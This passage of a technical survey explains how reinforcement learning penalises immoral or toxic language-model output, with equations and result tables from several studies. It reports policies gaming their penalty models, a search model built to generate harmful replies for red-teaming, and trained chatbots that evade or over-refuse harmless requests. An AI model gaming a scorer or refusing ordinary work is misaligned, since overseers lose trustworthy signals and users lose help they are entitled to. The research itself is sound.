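Over many samples, much of this misplaced penalty cancels out. Kind replies also contain "Your singing is", and their positive advantages make those tokens more likely again. The insult occurs mainly in penalised replies, so little offsets the drop in its probability. The cancellation requires varied samples. If every reply that mentions the singer's voice is cruel, the penalties don't separate the insult from the subject, and training may teach the policy to avoid both.

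Scoring parts of a reply separately would target the penalty more precisely. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) describes a form of GRPO that scores intermediate steps and gives each token the sum of the normalised rewards from later steps. The penalty for an insult would then also count against the tokens before it, but not those after it. This approach suits mathematical solutions, which have identifiable steps. It may suit moral judgments less well, because a speaker may quote an insult and then condemn it.

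Reply length can also affect the update. In the *RLP* example, the algorithm divides each advantage by the number of tokens in the reply. For the same advantage, the update to each token is therefore a tenth as strong in a penalised 100-token reply as in a 10-token one, so training reduces the probability of an insult more slowly when it appears in a long reply.

### What PPO and GRPO add

Generating replies is expensive, so PPO can use one batch for several updates. After the first update, however, the policy differs from the one that produced the batch. PPO corrects for this with the ratio ρ, the token's probability now divided by its probability when the policy sampled it. For an advantage A, the algorithm maximises

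min(ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A)

The clip function keeps the ratio between the two limits. Suppose ε is 0.2 and a penalised token had a probability of 10%. Once updates have lowered it to 8%, that sample has no further effect. If an update has instead raised it to 13%, the sample still pushes it down. A single large penalty therefore can't keep lowering a token's probability through repeated use of the same batch. *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control* (2026) notes that many recent algorithms still use an objective of this kind.

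PPO's separate baseline network, called the value network or critic, predicts the final reward from the text so far. If the prediction drops sharply after an insult, PPO can attribute most of the penalty to the insult. But the survey *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the extra network requires more memory and computation, and that its estimates can be inaccurate for long replies and make training unstable.

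GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, drops the value network. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) points out that this network is typically as large as the policy itself. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward instead, then divides by the spread of the rewards:

advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose one of eight equally useful replies has a penalty of 1 and the rest have none. The average reward is −0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the penalised reply has an advantage of −2.65 and each of the others has +0.38. If four of the eight have the penalty, the advantages are −1 for those four and +1 for the others. If all eight have it, every advantage is zero and the penalty has no effect on the update.

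Dividing by the standard deviation also gives the developer less control over the size of the penalty. When replies are equally useful, doubling the penalty weight doubles both the differences between their rewards and the standard deviation, so the advantages stay the same. The weight still determines how much the penalty counts relative to differences in usefulness. The division can also inflate trivial differences. Two equally useful replies with penalties of 0.01 and 0.02 get advantages of +1 and −1, the same as if their penalties were 0 and 1, so a scorer's small random errors can have as much influence as a real moral difference.

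PPO usually subtracts the KL penalty from the reward, while the standard version of GRPO adds it to the loss, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains.

### What remains under a KL penalty

Without a KL penalty, the policy with the highest average reward would never produce a penalised reply if an equally useful, unpenalised one were available. But it might also produce nonsense. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained GPT-2 towards positive sentiment without a KL penalty, and the model continued a love story with "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!"

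With the penalty, the algorithm maximises the average of

R(y) − β · log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

where π_ref is again the reference model. Korbak and colleagues prove the formula for the best policy given earlier, which for a single reward R is

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(R(y)/β) / Z

where Z rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Substituting this into the objective turns it into

β · log Z − β · KL(π, π*)

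The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The second contains the KL divergence between π and π*, which is zero if the two are identical and positive otherwise. The objective is therefore highest when π = π*.

Suppose the reference model produces an immoral reply 20% of the time, the penalty is 1 and β is 0.5. Multiplying the reply's weight of 0.2 by exp(−1/0.5), or about 0.135, reduces it to 0.027, while the other replies keep a combined weight of 0.8. Rescaling the weights to sum to 1 gives the immoral reply a probability of 0.027/0.827, or about 3.3%. To bring it below 0.1%, the developer would have to raise the penalty to about 2.8 or lower β to about 0.18.

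The best policy reduces rare and common immoral replies by the same factor relative to acceptable ones. A reply that the reference model produces once in 10,000 samples would fall to about once in 74,000. Training may take very long to reach that rate, because the gradient for such a rare reply is tiny. Even for common text, Ziegler and colleagues found a significant gap between their trained policy and the calculated optimum after two million samples, although more training largely closed it.

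In some experiments, β also varied. It rose by up to 2% per update if the policy drifted further from the reference model than a chosen target, and fell if the policy stayed too close. This makes the drift predictable, but the penalty for moving away from an immoral reply changes during training.

### Searching for rare bad replies

Rare immoral replies still matter when a chatbot has many users, but ordinary training would almost never sample a one-in-a-million one. Even an immoral reply with a probability of 0.1% appears in less than 1% of groups of eight samples.

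Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, present a method called RePULSe that looks for these replies deliberately. It trains a second language model alongside the policy, with the aim of producing replies in proportion to

π(y) · exp(−k · r(y))

where r is the reward and k a positive number. The exponential favours replies with low rewards. The factor π(y) favours those that the policy might actually produce, so the search doesn't waste effort on bad text that the policy would never write.

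If an immoral reply has a probability of 0.1% and a reward of −1, and all other replies have a reward of 0, a perfect search model with k = 10 would produce the immoral reply 96% of the time. The real search model is imperfect, so the algorithm reweights the model's samples to bring them closer to the target. It then combines an ordinary REINFORCE update on the policy's own replies with an extra step, scaled by α, that lowers the probability of the bad replies the search model found. With α = 0.1, the extra step pushes down the immoral reply in the simplified policy about 100 times as strongly as the ordinary update does.

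The extra step has no baseline and lowers the probability of every reply the search finds. Zhao and colleagues first tried applying REINFORCE to the bad replies, using the average reward of those replies as the baseline. This reinforced the least bad ones, and the policy quickly learned to produce bad replies that were not quite the worst.

In their first test, Zhao and colleagues had a small version of GPT-2 complete "This man is a" with at most two tokens. They listed the tokens they counted as bad, mostly swear words, and because the replies were so short, they could calculate the exact probability of producing a bad token. REINFORCE and PPO lowered this probability quickly at first and then made little further progress. RePULSe kept lowering it and finished much lower, with nearly the same average reward. Without a KL penalty, however, the policy ended up producing completions such as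 "member member", which the toxicity classifier rated favourably.

Zhao and colleagues also trained chatbots of 135 million and 1 billion parameters on 20,000 prompts, some written to provoke harmful replies. They counted a reply as bad if its reward fell below a threshold, set so that mostly egregious replies fell below it. Because RePULSe samples from two models, they gave it half as many policy updates as the other methods. It still achieved a better trade-off between average reward, including the KL penalty, and the rate of bad replies. For the smaller model, this advantage appeared only at low rates of bad replies.

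An ablation supports using a separate search model. When the researchers instead searched for bad replies among the policy's own samples, the trade-off was worse, because a policy that has learned to avoid bad replies rarely produces them. RePULSe also appeared to make the chatbots more resistant to an attack that appends an optimised string of tokens to a harmful prompt, but that test used only ten prompts.

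The chatbot tests used the same reward model to train the policies and to identify bad replies, so any kind of bad reply it failed to detect would be missed in both training and evaluation. The replies were also short, at most 20 tokens for the smaller chatbot and 100 for the larger one. Zhao and colleagues expect the search to be harder when the starting model rarely produces bad replies, since the search model then has few examples to learn from. When training was far from finished, RePULSe did worse than competing methods that had twice as many policy updates.

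The search model is a risk because it is built to produce the text the developer wants to prevent. Zhao and colleagues warn that a capable search model could do serious harm if someone stole or released it. They add that the method creates no new capability, since ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward's sign reversed does something similar.

### A reversed sign

In 2019, OpenAI accidentally trained a model to write the text that people rated worst. Ziegler and colleagues were training GPT-2 to write positive text when a change to their code reversed the sign of the reward. This alone would normally produce gibberish, because reversing the whole reward turns "reward minus KL penalty" into "KL penalty minus reward", which rewards the policy for drifting away from natural language. But the same bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, so the policy stayed close to natural language.

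The instructions told annotators to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative, even if its tone was cheerful. Because the sign of the reward was reversed, the policy soon wrote only sexually explicit text, even when the prompt was innocent. Under the formula for the best policy, the penalty in the earlier example lowers the probability of an immoral reply from 20% to 3.3%. Reversing the sign of that penalty raises the probability from 20% to 65% instead.

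OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT-2 from human preferences* (2019) reports that nobody stopped the run because the researchers were asleep, and they noticed the problem only when training had finished. They suggested giving annotators an equivalent of Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any worker stop the production line. An automatic check could serve the same purpose by scoring a few fixed examples and halting the run if an obviously vile reply gets a higher combined reward than a decent one.

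Such a check would also catch a scorer that has learned to favour harmful replies. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) fine-tuned reward models on 1,000 pairs of replies about medicine or finance that included harmful content. The models then scored harmful replies above harmless ones on general questions as well. A control model trained to prefer the politer of two sound medical replies did not. Language models trained on the same pairs changed much less than the reward models. A reward model with this preference would reward a policy for harmful replies even if every sign in the code were correct.

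### The puzzle in Peng and colleagues' loss

The first papers to train GPT-2 against a moral classifier describe their method as policy-gradient reinforcement learning, but their equations don't contain the REINFORCE update. Peng and colleagues start from the usual loss for predicting a word, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a target word. Lowering this loss makes the target more likely. In the January 2020 version, they average the word losses over a sentence that GPT-2 has generated and add a penalty:

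loss = average word loss + ρ · (1 − C) · (1 − 0.05i)

C is the classifier's output, 1 for an acceptable sentence and 0 for a norm-breaking one. ρ sets the strength of the penalty, which shrinks as i, the number of training rounds, increases.

The classifier scores a finished sentence, and a tiny change in GPT-2's weights doesn't change that sentence's score, so the penalty added to the loss has zero gradient. A flagged sentence has a higher loss, but the weights change exactly as they would have without the classifier. REINFORCE avoids this by multiplying the score by ∇log π, the gradient of the log-probability that GPT-2 assigns to the sentence, which does depend on the weights.

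In the published version, Peng and colleagues make the penalty proportional to the average word loss. The total becomes

loss = average word loss × (1 + ρ · (1 − C) · (1 − 0.05i))

If gradients also flow through the word loss inside the penalty, the classifier affects training. With ρ = 1, a flagged sentence has almost twice the usual effect in the first round. But this pushes GPT-2 towards the target words, so the result depends on what those words are.

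If the targets are the words that GPT-2 has just generated, the loss makes norm-breaking sentences more likely. Apart from differences in length, it is equivalent to REINFORCE with a reward of about 2 for flagged sentences and 1 for acceptable ones. Subtracting a constant from every reward doesn't change the expected update, so this is the same as rewarding only the flagged sentences. To penalise them, the extra term would need the opposite sign.

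The loss could work if the targets came from elsewhere, such as the sentence that actually follows in the source story. A flagged attempt would then train GPT-2 to imitate the original text more strongly, making the target words more likely and the norm-breaking words less likely. The paper calls the targets "ground truth", which fits this reading. But it defines the loss over the sentence that GPT-2 generated, and doesn't explain where a ground truth for that sentence comes from.

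In the published training procedure, the loss is "added to each logit", the logits being the scores that the softmax converts into word probabilities. Adding the same number to every logit leaves those probabilities unchanged, so the description doesn't explain how training makes penalised replies less likely. Crowd workers did find fewer norm-breaking sentences after training, so the program may have differed from the equations, or the improvement may have come from another part of the procedure. Anyone reproducing the method would be safer using REINFORCE or PPO than the published formula.

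### Quark: learning from labelled levels

Word prediction can serve as a reliable way to learn from bad replies if the model also learns that they are bad. Lu, Welleck and colleagues, in *Quark* (2022), do this by attaching a label for the reward level to each example. The algorithm repeats three steps:

1. The policy generates replies, a scorer rates them, and the algorithm adds them to a pool.
2. The algorithm sorts the pool by reward and divides it into equal parts, five in the toxicity experiments. Each part has its own label, a special token that goes in front of the prompt.
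3. The policy trains to predict each reply from its prompt and label, with a KL penalty for drifting from the reference model.

After the first round, the policy generates new replies with the highest label in front of the prompt, both during and after training. It learns to continue "Hello" with an insult when the prompt has the lowest label, and with something like "how are you?" when it has the highest. Training teaches the policy which label the insult belongs to, without directly lowering the insult's probability, and users get replies generated with a different label.

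Quark needs no value network, baseline or clipping. It also keeps old replies in its training pool, so it can keep learning from an insult produced in the first round after the policy has stopped producing it. REINFORCE has to sample the insult again to learn more from it. In Lu and colleagues' own comparison, Quark's output was slightly less toxic than PPO's, and Quark took less time to train.

The replies are sorted by reward and split into equal-sized levels, so only the order of the rewards matters. If 2% of the pool is immoral, only a tenth of the replies in the lowest fifth are immoral, and the label for that level no longer stands for immorality. The highest level can still contain the best replies, but the policy learns less clearly what to avoid.

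Quark also computes its KL penalty in the opposite direction from PPO. PPO averages over text that the policy produces, so the penalty for abandoning a token is small. Quark averages over the reference model's probabilities, so the penalty grows without limit as the policy's probability for a token approaches zero. If the reference model gives a token a 20% probability and the policy reduces this to one in a million, Quark's penalty is about ten times PPO's at the same β. The larger penalty preserves variety, but it also makes it harder to eliminate a slur that the reference model often used.

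The policy also keeps what it learned about the lower levels. Anyone who can put the lowest label in front of a prompt can ask for the kind of text the training was meant to prevent, so a developer would have to stop users from adding those labels.

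## How much immoral output the method has removed in experiments

Crowd workers found fewer norm-breaking sentences in GPT-2's output after Peng and colleagues trained it against their classifier. The size of the drop depends on the kind of text and on whether people or the classifier counted the sentences.

### Norm-breaking sentences from GPT-2

Peng and colleagues used the smallest version of GPT-2, with 117 million parameters. They trained it to imitate one collection of texts, then trained it again with the classifier's penalty. The model continued sentences from that collection before and after the second round of training. The classifier labelled the continuations. At least three crowd workers also labelled each sentence, and the researchers used their majority verdict.

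Repeat experiments used classifiers for toxic comments and negative reviews. In each, one model learned only from toxic or negative texts and another from an even mix. The table shows the percentage of sentences flagged before and after the penalty training.

| Text that GPT-2 imitated | Classifier's count | People's count | Relative drop, people's count | Perplexity | Test sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
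| ROCstories | 64.15 → 26.42 | 58.49 → 22.64 | 61% | 81.1 → 83.0 | 50 |
| Plotto | 81.25 → 59.18 | 72.91 → 53.06 | 27% | 34.3 → 32.3 | 50 |
| Science-fiction plots | 35.11 → 15.79 | 26.58 → 18.27 | 31% | 23.9 → 24.5 | 300 |
| Toxic comments only | 59.03 → 27.75 | 57.01 → 30.70 | 46% | 54.8 → 62.3 | 200 |
| Mixed comments | 37.89 → 24.79 | 33.04 → 28.76 | 13% | 50.5 → 60.1 | 200 |
| Negative reviews only | 71.13 → 45.36 | 76.29 → 42.27 | 45% | 83.7 → 83.4 | 100 |
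| Mixed reviews | 44.33 → 35.05 | 36.08 → 29.90 | 17% | 91.9 → 90.3 | 100 |

The paper's main figure, a reduction of 27–61%, comes from the three story collections. Perplexity hardly changed on those, so GPT-2 did not break fewer norms simply by becoming incoherent. Perplexity rose by 14% and 19% on the two sets of comments.

The tests are small. On ROCstories, the number of norm-breaking sentences fell from about 30 out of 50 to about 12, too large a drop to attribute to chance. The 20-point drop on Plotto is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval of 1 to 38 points. The interval for the 8-point drop on science fiction is about 2 to 15 points, and the 4-point drop on mixed comments could easily be chance.

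On science fiction, the number of sentences flagged by the classifier fell by 55%, while the number flagged by people fell by only 31%. The classifier flagged more sentences than people did before training and fewer afterwards. GPT-2 may have learned partly to avoid sentences that the classifier flags, including some that people never minded, while the classifier missed some that people do object to. The same reversal occurred in both runs on comments, but not on ROCstories, Plotto or the reviews.

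Peng and colleagues compared each model only with its own earlier version, not with a model that had the same extra training without the classifier, so the experiment can't show how much of the drop came from the penalty. The crowd workers also counted neutral sentences as acceptable, so replacing an immoral act with a neutral one, such as the villain walking into a room, would count as an improvement.

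Peng and colleagues also tested whether sentiment could serve as a proxy for norms. They labelled 300 sentences from the science-fiction plots and 300 from GPT-2 with both the norm classifier and SentiWordNet, a resource that rates words as positive or negative. The labels conflicted in 46.92% of sentences, about as often as unrelated labels might. The norm classifier was wrong on fewer than one in five of GPT-2's science-fiction sentences, so its errors explain only part of the conflict. A policy trained to sound cheerful would therefore still describe many norm-breaking acts and would lose many harmless sad ones.

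### Quark's toxicity scores

Lu and colleagues tested Quark on a much larger scale, with a bigger GPT-2 and 10,000 prompts. The non-toxic prompts came from a collection designed to draw toxic text out of language models. Each model wrote 25 replies per prompt, and Perspective, the public toxicity detector, scored them all. The table gives the percentage of prompts for which at least one reply was toxic. The last column gives the same measure for creative-writing prompts, which the researchers had not used in training.

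| Model | Prompts with a toxic reply | Average of the highest toxicity per prompt | Perplexity | Creative-writing prompts with a toxic reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 52.0% | 0.527 | 11.3 | 61.0% |
| Further training on non-toxic text | 36.0% | 0.428 | 31.2 | 36.3% |
| PPO | 4.4% | 0.218 | 14.3 | 4.8% |
| Quark | 3.5% | 0.196 | 12.5 | 1.8% |

Reinforcement learning removed over 90% of the toxic cases as measured by Perspective, and the two algorithms' results were much closer to each other than to GPT-2's. But Perspective also supplied the reward for training both algorithms.

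Human raters saw a much smaller difference. When they compared pairs of replies, they judged Quark's less toxic than GPT-2's in 21% of cases, more toxic in 7%, and no different in the rest. When they compared Quark with PPO on the main prompts, they judged each less toxic in 12% of cases, although according to the paper's text, raters found Quark less toxic than every alternative. The split was also 12% each way between Quark and the model trained further on non-toxic text, even though Perspective classified a reply as toxic for ten times as many prompts with that model as with Quark.

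Much of this gap comes from the design of the two tests. If every prompt were equally risky, a 52% chance of at least one toxic reply in 25 would mean about 3% of individual replies were toxic. For Quark, the figure would be about 0.14%. Raters who see one reply from each model will rarely see a toxic one from either, so their ratings support the claim that toxicity fell but can't confirm by how much.

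Reducing toxicity can also make text less varied. When Lu and colleagues trained only on the highest-scoring fifth of the replies, the share of validation prompts with a toxic reply fell from 3.5% to 1.4%, but the measure of distinct word pairs fell from 0.79 to 0.43 and perplexity rose from 12.7 to 21.9.

### A penalty in the reward or a ban at the moment of choice

The Jiminy Cricket games are a comparison case, because the language model was not the policy being trained. GPT-2 proposed actions, and a separate network learned by Q-learning which one to take. Q-learning estimates the future reward from each action, and the program favours actions with high estimates.

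Hendrycks and colleagues tested two ways of using a moral scorer, a language model trained on the commonsense part of ETHICS. One subtracted 0.5 from the reward whenever the program took an action that the scorer flagged. The other left the reward alone and subtracted 10 from the estimated value of a flagged action just before the program chose, which in effect banned it. To find out how much the scorer's mistakes mattered, the researchers also ran both versions with the games' own moral annotations, which served as perfect labels.

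The experiments covered 25 games, each played from five starting points. The immorality score is the total severity of all bad acts towards others in one episode of up to 100 actions.

| Use of the scorer | Labels | Average immorality | Reduction | Share of game completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3.13 | – | 3.68% |
| Penalty in the reward | trained scorer | 2.15 | 31% | 3.68% |
| Deduction at the choice | trained scorer | 1.90 | 39% | 3.64% |
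| Penalty in the reward | perfect | 1.26 | 60% | 3.64% |
| Deduction at the choice | perfect | 0.13 | 96% | 3.52% |

The paper's text describes the drop in immorality from 3.13 to 1.90 as a 64% reduction, but the figures in its tables show a 39% reduction. Half of that reduction comes from two games, *Starcross* and *Moonmist*, and immorality rose in three games.

Even with perfect labels, adding a penalty to the reward left 40% of the immorality. One reason is that the games reward immoral behaviour. In walkthroughs by human experts, 17.2% of the actions that earned points were immoral. If killing a creature earns 1 point, a penalty of 0.5 still leaves a net reward of 0.5.

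The network also had to learn about the penalty by trial and error. Within 15,000 training steps, it had to take immoral actions, receive lower rewards, adjust its estimates and apply those adjustments to new situations. Deducting the penalty when an action is chosen requires no such learning because the deduction applies the first time an action comes up.

Even a fully learned penalty may be too weak, because the program chooses its actions partly at random. If it converts estimated action values into probabilities with a softmax, lowering an action's value by 0.5 multiplies its odds by exp(−0.5), or 0.61, while lowering it by 10 multiplies them by 0.00005. The reported figures include these random choices because they are averages over the last 50 episodes of training. A larger reward penalty would probably have removed more immoral output, but the comparison includes only a penalty of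 0.5.

Likewise, a language model trained under a KL penalty will still give immoral replies if the moral penalty is too small, however accurate the scorer is. The drawbacks of the ban are that the scorer has to run at every move and has to rate each action before its consequences are known, whereas a reward can take them into account.

The trained scorer answered only 63.4% of a hard set of commonsense questions correctly. Converting its output to a yes or no worked better than using its probability directly. With the probability-based penalty, immorality was 2.42, compared with 1.90 for the yes-or-no version, and the program completed less of the games.

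With a scorer trained to rate how pleasant a situation is, overall immorality was 2.44. But immorality from the most serious acts (degree 3) fell to 0.040 per episode, compared with 0.054 with the commonsense scorer.

On average, these programs all completed less than 4% of a game, so they had few chances to do harm. The expert walkthroughs, which reach the end, have an immorality score of 14.12. Immorality per percentage point of progress was 0.85 for the program without a penalty, 0.52 for the program with the trained scorer's penalty, and 0.14 for the experts.

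### Separate penalties for separate moral concerns

A single score can't distinguish cruelty from disobedience. Sagar, in *Patronus*, gives each event in five of these games up to ten labels, one for the virtue and one for the vice in each of five moral foundations. The method lowers an action's estimated value at the moment of choice by

10 × Σ wᵢ · (viceᵢ − virtueᵢ)

where wᵢ is the weight of foundation i. With all five weights at 0.2, a harmful act loses 2 points and an act that is both harmful and unfair loses 4. Sagar also took weights from American survey data. A harmful act loses 2.62 points under the liberal profile and 1.95 under the conservative one.

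With equal weights, vices per 1% of game progress fell from 0.09 to 0.03, while completion fell only from 6.55% to 6.29%. With the scorer from the original Jiminy Cricket study, the vice rate was 0.10, no better than with no treatment. The comparison is uneven because that scorer rated an action from its wording, whereas the new method looked up the label of the event the action would cause. The experiment used the same labels to count vices.

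The labels came from Alibaba's language model Qwen3-14B. Sagar checked 150 of them and agreed completely with 70.7%, but found 19.3% entirely wrong. Three labelling runs had produced closely matching labels, so the model was repeating many of its mistakes.

A labelling error inflated the virtue score. In the game *Enchanter*, a player who tries to walk into danger gets a warning and stays put, and Qwen labelled this as an act of care by the player. Because virtues raise an action's value, the trained programs kept triggering these warnings. Their virtue score was 0.07 per 1% of progress, against 0.01 for the untreated program. Without this game, that advantage almost disappeared, but the drop in vices, from 0.06 to 0.02, remained.

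The results for the political profiles are weak. The conservative weights are almost equal, all between 0.190 and 0.215, yet the conservative program completed 5.82% of the games, compared with 6.29% for the equal-weight program, and had a vice score of 0.04 instead of 0.03. The liberal and moderate programs differed less from the equal-weight one. Harm also made up 63.5% of all labels, so the weights for the other foundations applied to only the remaining 36.5%.

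### Moral rewards for choices

More recent experiments with language models mostly reward choices rather than penalise immoral text. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) wrote the moral rule into a game, so they needed no moral scorer. They had Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly. Players get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 4 and the other gets nothing.

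The duty-based reward subtracts 3 points for defecting against an opponent who cooperated on the previous move. Defecting earns 1 point more than cooperating in a single round, whatever the opponent does. So any penalty above 1 makes cooperation the better immediate reply to that opponent, even when the model also earns the game's points. The utilitarian reward is the sum of both players' points.

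The researchers ran 1,000 rounds of PPO updates and repeated each experiment five times. Against an opponent that copied the model's last move, a model trained only on the game's points defected. With the duty-based reward, the model avoided the forbidden move nearly 100% of the time, and with the utilitarian reward, both sides cooperated. When the reward combined the game's points with the penalty, the model cooperated about half the time but still avoided defecting against a cooperator.

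Tennant and colleagues also trained models on a selfish reward for 500 rounds before switching to a moral one. Cooperation recovered only partly over the next 500 rounds, though in later tests these models played much like models trained on the moral reward from the start. In four other games with new names for the moves, models with duty-based training almost always followed the rule. Models with utilitarian training cooperated every time, even in a game where the best joint result requires defection.

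These results show that policy-gradient training can teach a model an exact rule and override a selfish habit. However, the model replied only with one of two move names, so the results are weak evidence of how it would behave in open conversation. Its behaviour also changed when the researchers swapped the meanings of the two names used in training, which suggests it had partly learned to prefer particular words.

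An and Du used written dilemmas instead of games. They trained a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters on 119 dilemmas for each ethical theory and tested it on 50 others. The model earned 3 points for a choice that fitted the theory, lost 1 for the wrong choice and lost 3 for an unclear answer. It also earned 0.3 points for each of the theory's typical words in its reasoning, up to 2 points.

The alignment score for utilitarianism rose from 0.207 to 0.964, and the score for duty-based ethics rose from 0.207 to 0.657. Training on virtue ethics lowered its score from the initial 0.586. An and Du attribute this to the model's existing preference for virtue ethics, but a score of 0.586 could still have risen considerably.

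An and Du calculate these scores by measuring how often the model's choices fit each theory and then applying a softmax, so the scores are not percentages of choices. The softmax can turn a moderate lead into a very high score. With a softmax temperature of 0.1, for instance, a lead of about 40 percentage points over the other two theories would produce a score of 0.964. They also report the best score that each model reached on the test dilemmas during training. The score for duty-based ethics peaked halfway through training and then declined.

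A higher score in this experiment does not necessarily mean less immoral output. In one dilemma, a wounded enemy soldier will soon be able to fight again. The utilitarian label is to kill him, while the labels for the other two theories are to refuse. A model trained on the utilitarian labels therefore earns a reward for choosing to kill him, which many people would call murder.

Duarte-Vasquez and colleagues found no improvement from reinforcement learning. They trained Flan-T5-XL, an older Google model, to judge the scenarios in ETHICS. One version learned from labelled examples, and two others used PPO. One PPO version got its rewards from small reward models trained on Gemini's preferences, and the other got them directly from a larger language model. The table shows how often each version's verdict matched the human label.

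| Part of ETHICS | Original model | Labelled examples | PPO, trained reward model | PPO, language model as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense | 52.0% | 62.7% | 52.3% | 51.3% |
| Virtue | 55.5% | 78.6% | 56.4% | 56.6% |
| Utilitarianism | 33.3% | 96.9% | 32.2% | 33.6% |
| Duty | 51.2% | 48.5% | 51.9% | 51.4% |
| Justice | 57.9% | 61.5% | 59.5% | 57.0% |

Even leaving out utilitarianism, with its telltale scenario order, labelled examples clearly beat PPO on commonsense and virtue.

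PPO seems to have failed to raise the reward, perhaps because the scores of good and bad replies were too close together to guide training. Duarte-Vasquez and colleagues instead suspect reward hacking. They found that both kinds of reward gave well-reasoned replies only 0 to 0.3 points out of 1, and they argue that the policy did better by returning to generic replies. Their own comparisons make this doubtful, because in every part of ETHICS the reward models scored the replies of the version trained on labelled examples above the PPO version's in 51% to 85% of cases. If the policy had learned to exploit the reward models, its replies should have scored higher.

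### Grading with the training scorer

Most of these experiments measure success with the scorer that supplied the reward, or with labels from the same source, which can overstate the reduction. Suppose 100 of a policy's 1,000 replies are immoral, and the penalty model detects 80 of them. Training removes those 80 but shifts some of their probability to immoral replies that the penalty model misses, which increase from 20 to 30. The measured reduction would be 100%, but a person would still find 30 immoral replies, so the true reduction is 70%.

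| Experiment | Source of the training signal | Source of the main measure | Separate check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | norm classifier | same classifier, and people | crowd workers |
| Lu and colleagues | Perspective | Perspective | crowd workers, on pairs of replies |
| Hendrycks and colleagues, trained scorer | model trained on ETHICS | annotations of the games | the measure is already separate |
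| Sagar | labels from Qwen | same labels | one person, on the labels only |
| Tennant and colleagues | exact rule | same rule | not needed for an exact rule |
| An and Du | labels from Claude | labels from Claude on new dilemmas | none |
| Duarte-Vasquez and colleagues | preferences of language models | human labels in ETHICS | the measure is already separate |

Testing on new prompts does not reveal a model's consistent moral mistakes if that model decides the right answers for both training and testing. An and Du kept their 50 test dilemmas out of training, but Claude decided the right answers in both sets, so repeating any consistent mistake of Claude's would count as success in both. Similarly, Singh, whose work builds on the prisoner's dilemma experiments, took the rewards for moral reasoning from another Claude model without checking its scores against people's moral judgments.

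The classifier can overstate or understate the drop. In the seven runs by Peng and colleagues, people found a clearly smaller relative drop than the classifier did on science fiction and mixed comments, but a larger one on purely negative reviews. The safest figures come from people who had no part in the reward, such as the crowd workers who found the large drop in harmful replies with Safe RLHF.

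In a more extreme case, De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues had their self-judging model score its own advice to users before and after training. By these scores, the share of evasive advice fell by 19.3 percentage points. When a larger model from the same family, which had taken no part in the training, scored the same replies, the drop was 10.6 points.

The trained model also became more willing to accept a user's one-sided account of a situation. The increase was 2.3 points when the model graded itself and 4.3 points when the larger model graded it. The two judges often disagreed about individual replies, so neither figure is exact, but the training looked better on both measures when the model graded itself.

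## How models avoid the penalty without giving better replies

A policy's penalty score can fall because its replies have become less immoral, because it has stopped answering, or because the penalty model fails to detect the faults in its new replies.

### Why refusal is the cheapest safe reply

Suppose a user asks how to get back at a sister who has stopped speaking to her. A good reply would take her anger seriously, steer her away from cruelty and suggest something she could do instead. The penalty model might penalise any sentence of that reply. "I can't help with that" carries almost no risk of a penalty, and the same words avoid one on thousands of other prompts. With a large penalty weight, training can reinforce the refusal as strongly as the good reply.

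Bai and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) report in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that many of their first policies gave the same exaggerated reply to every remotely sensitive question. For example, they recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. A policy could score well on prompts meant to provoke harm just by recognising them and declining, which is easier to learn than being helpful. The policy's harmlessness scores ended up near the top of the range in the comparison data, while its helpfulness scores stayed in the ordinary range.

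The labels made this worse because crowd workers trying to provoke the chatbot picked the more harmful of two replies at each turn, and the conversation continued from that reply. The data therefore included many bad replies to avoid but showed little about what an excellent reply to a harmful request looks like. The researchers wanted the chatbot to act as a "hostage negotiator", explaining what is wrong with a request and perhaps talking the person out of it. *Constitutional AI* (2022) adds that crowd workers had rewarded evasive replies to harmful prompts. After one objectionable question, the earlier assistant could stay evasive for the rest of the conversation.

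Bai and colleagues partly solved the problem by using a larger share of ordinary, helpfulness-related prompts during reinforcement learning. Helpfulness and harmlessness also conflicted in the reward models. Those trained only on harmlessness comparisons picked the more helpful of two replies significantly less often than chance. The conflict was weaker in larger reward models. Raising the weight of the harmlessness data from 1 to 10 reduced accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% for a model with 13 million parameters and by 1.5% for one with 52 billion.

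Helpfulness and harmlessness don't always conflict. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) compared reward models trained on helpfulness, on harmlessness and on both. The helpfulness models did best on standard helpfulness tests, but the harmlessness models did better on tests with replies that look helpful but are imprecise or misleading.

### How refusals spread to harmless requests

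A policy that learns to refuse harmful requests often starts refusing harmless ones that resemble them. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) fine-tuned three small models on toxic prompts paired with safe refusals. Two of them, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, then resisted more than 90% of harmful prompts, but their refusal rate on prompts that only sounded toxic rose above 20%. The researchers tracked one model during training and found that it began over-refusing early.

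Their explanation is that all prompts share the same weights. An update that makes a refusal more likely after one prompt also does so after any prompt that the network processes similarly. "How do I kill a person?" and "How do I kill a Python process?" share most of their words, so a model trained to refuse the first can also start refusing the second. These experiments trained on example replies, but policy-gradient updates also change shared weights.

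*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) supports this account. Models were more likely to refuse a harmless request the closer its meaning was to phrases they had learned to refuse. Training on harmless requests that resemble those phrases, instead of on generic harmless text, substantially reduced over-refusal in several model families without weakening their defences. However, the tests detected refusals mainly by keywords, so they could have missed more polite evasions.

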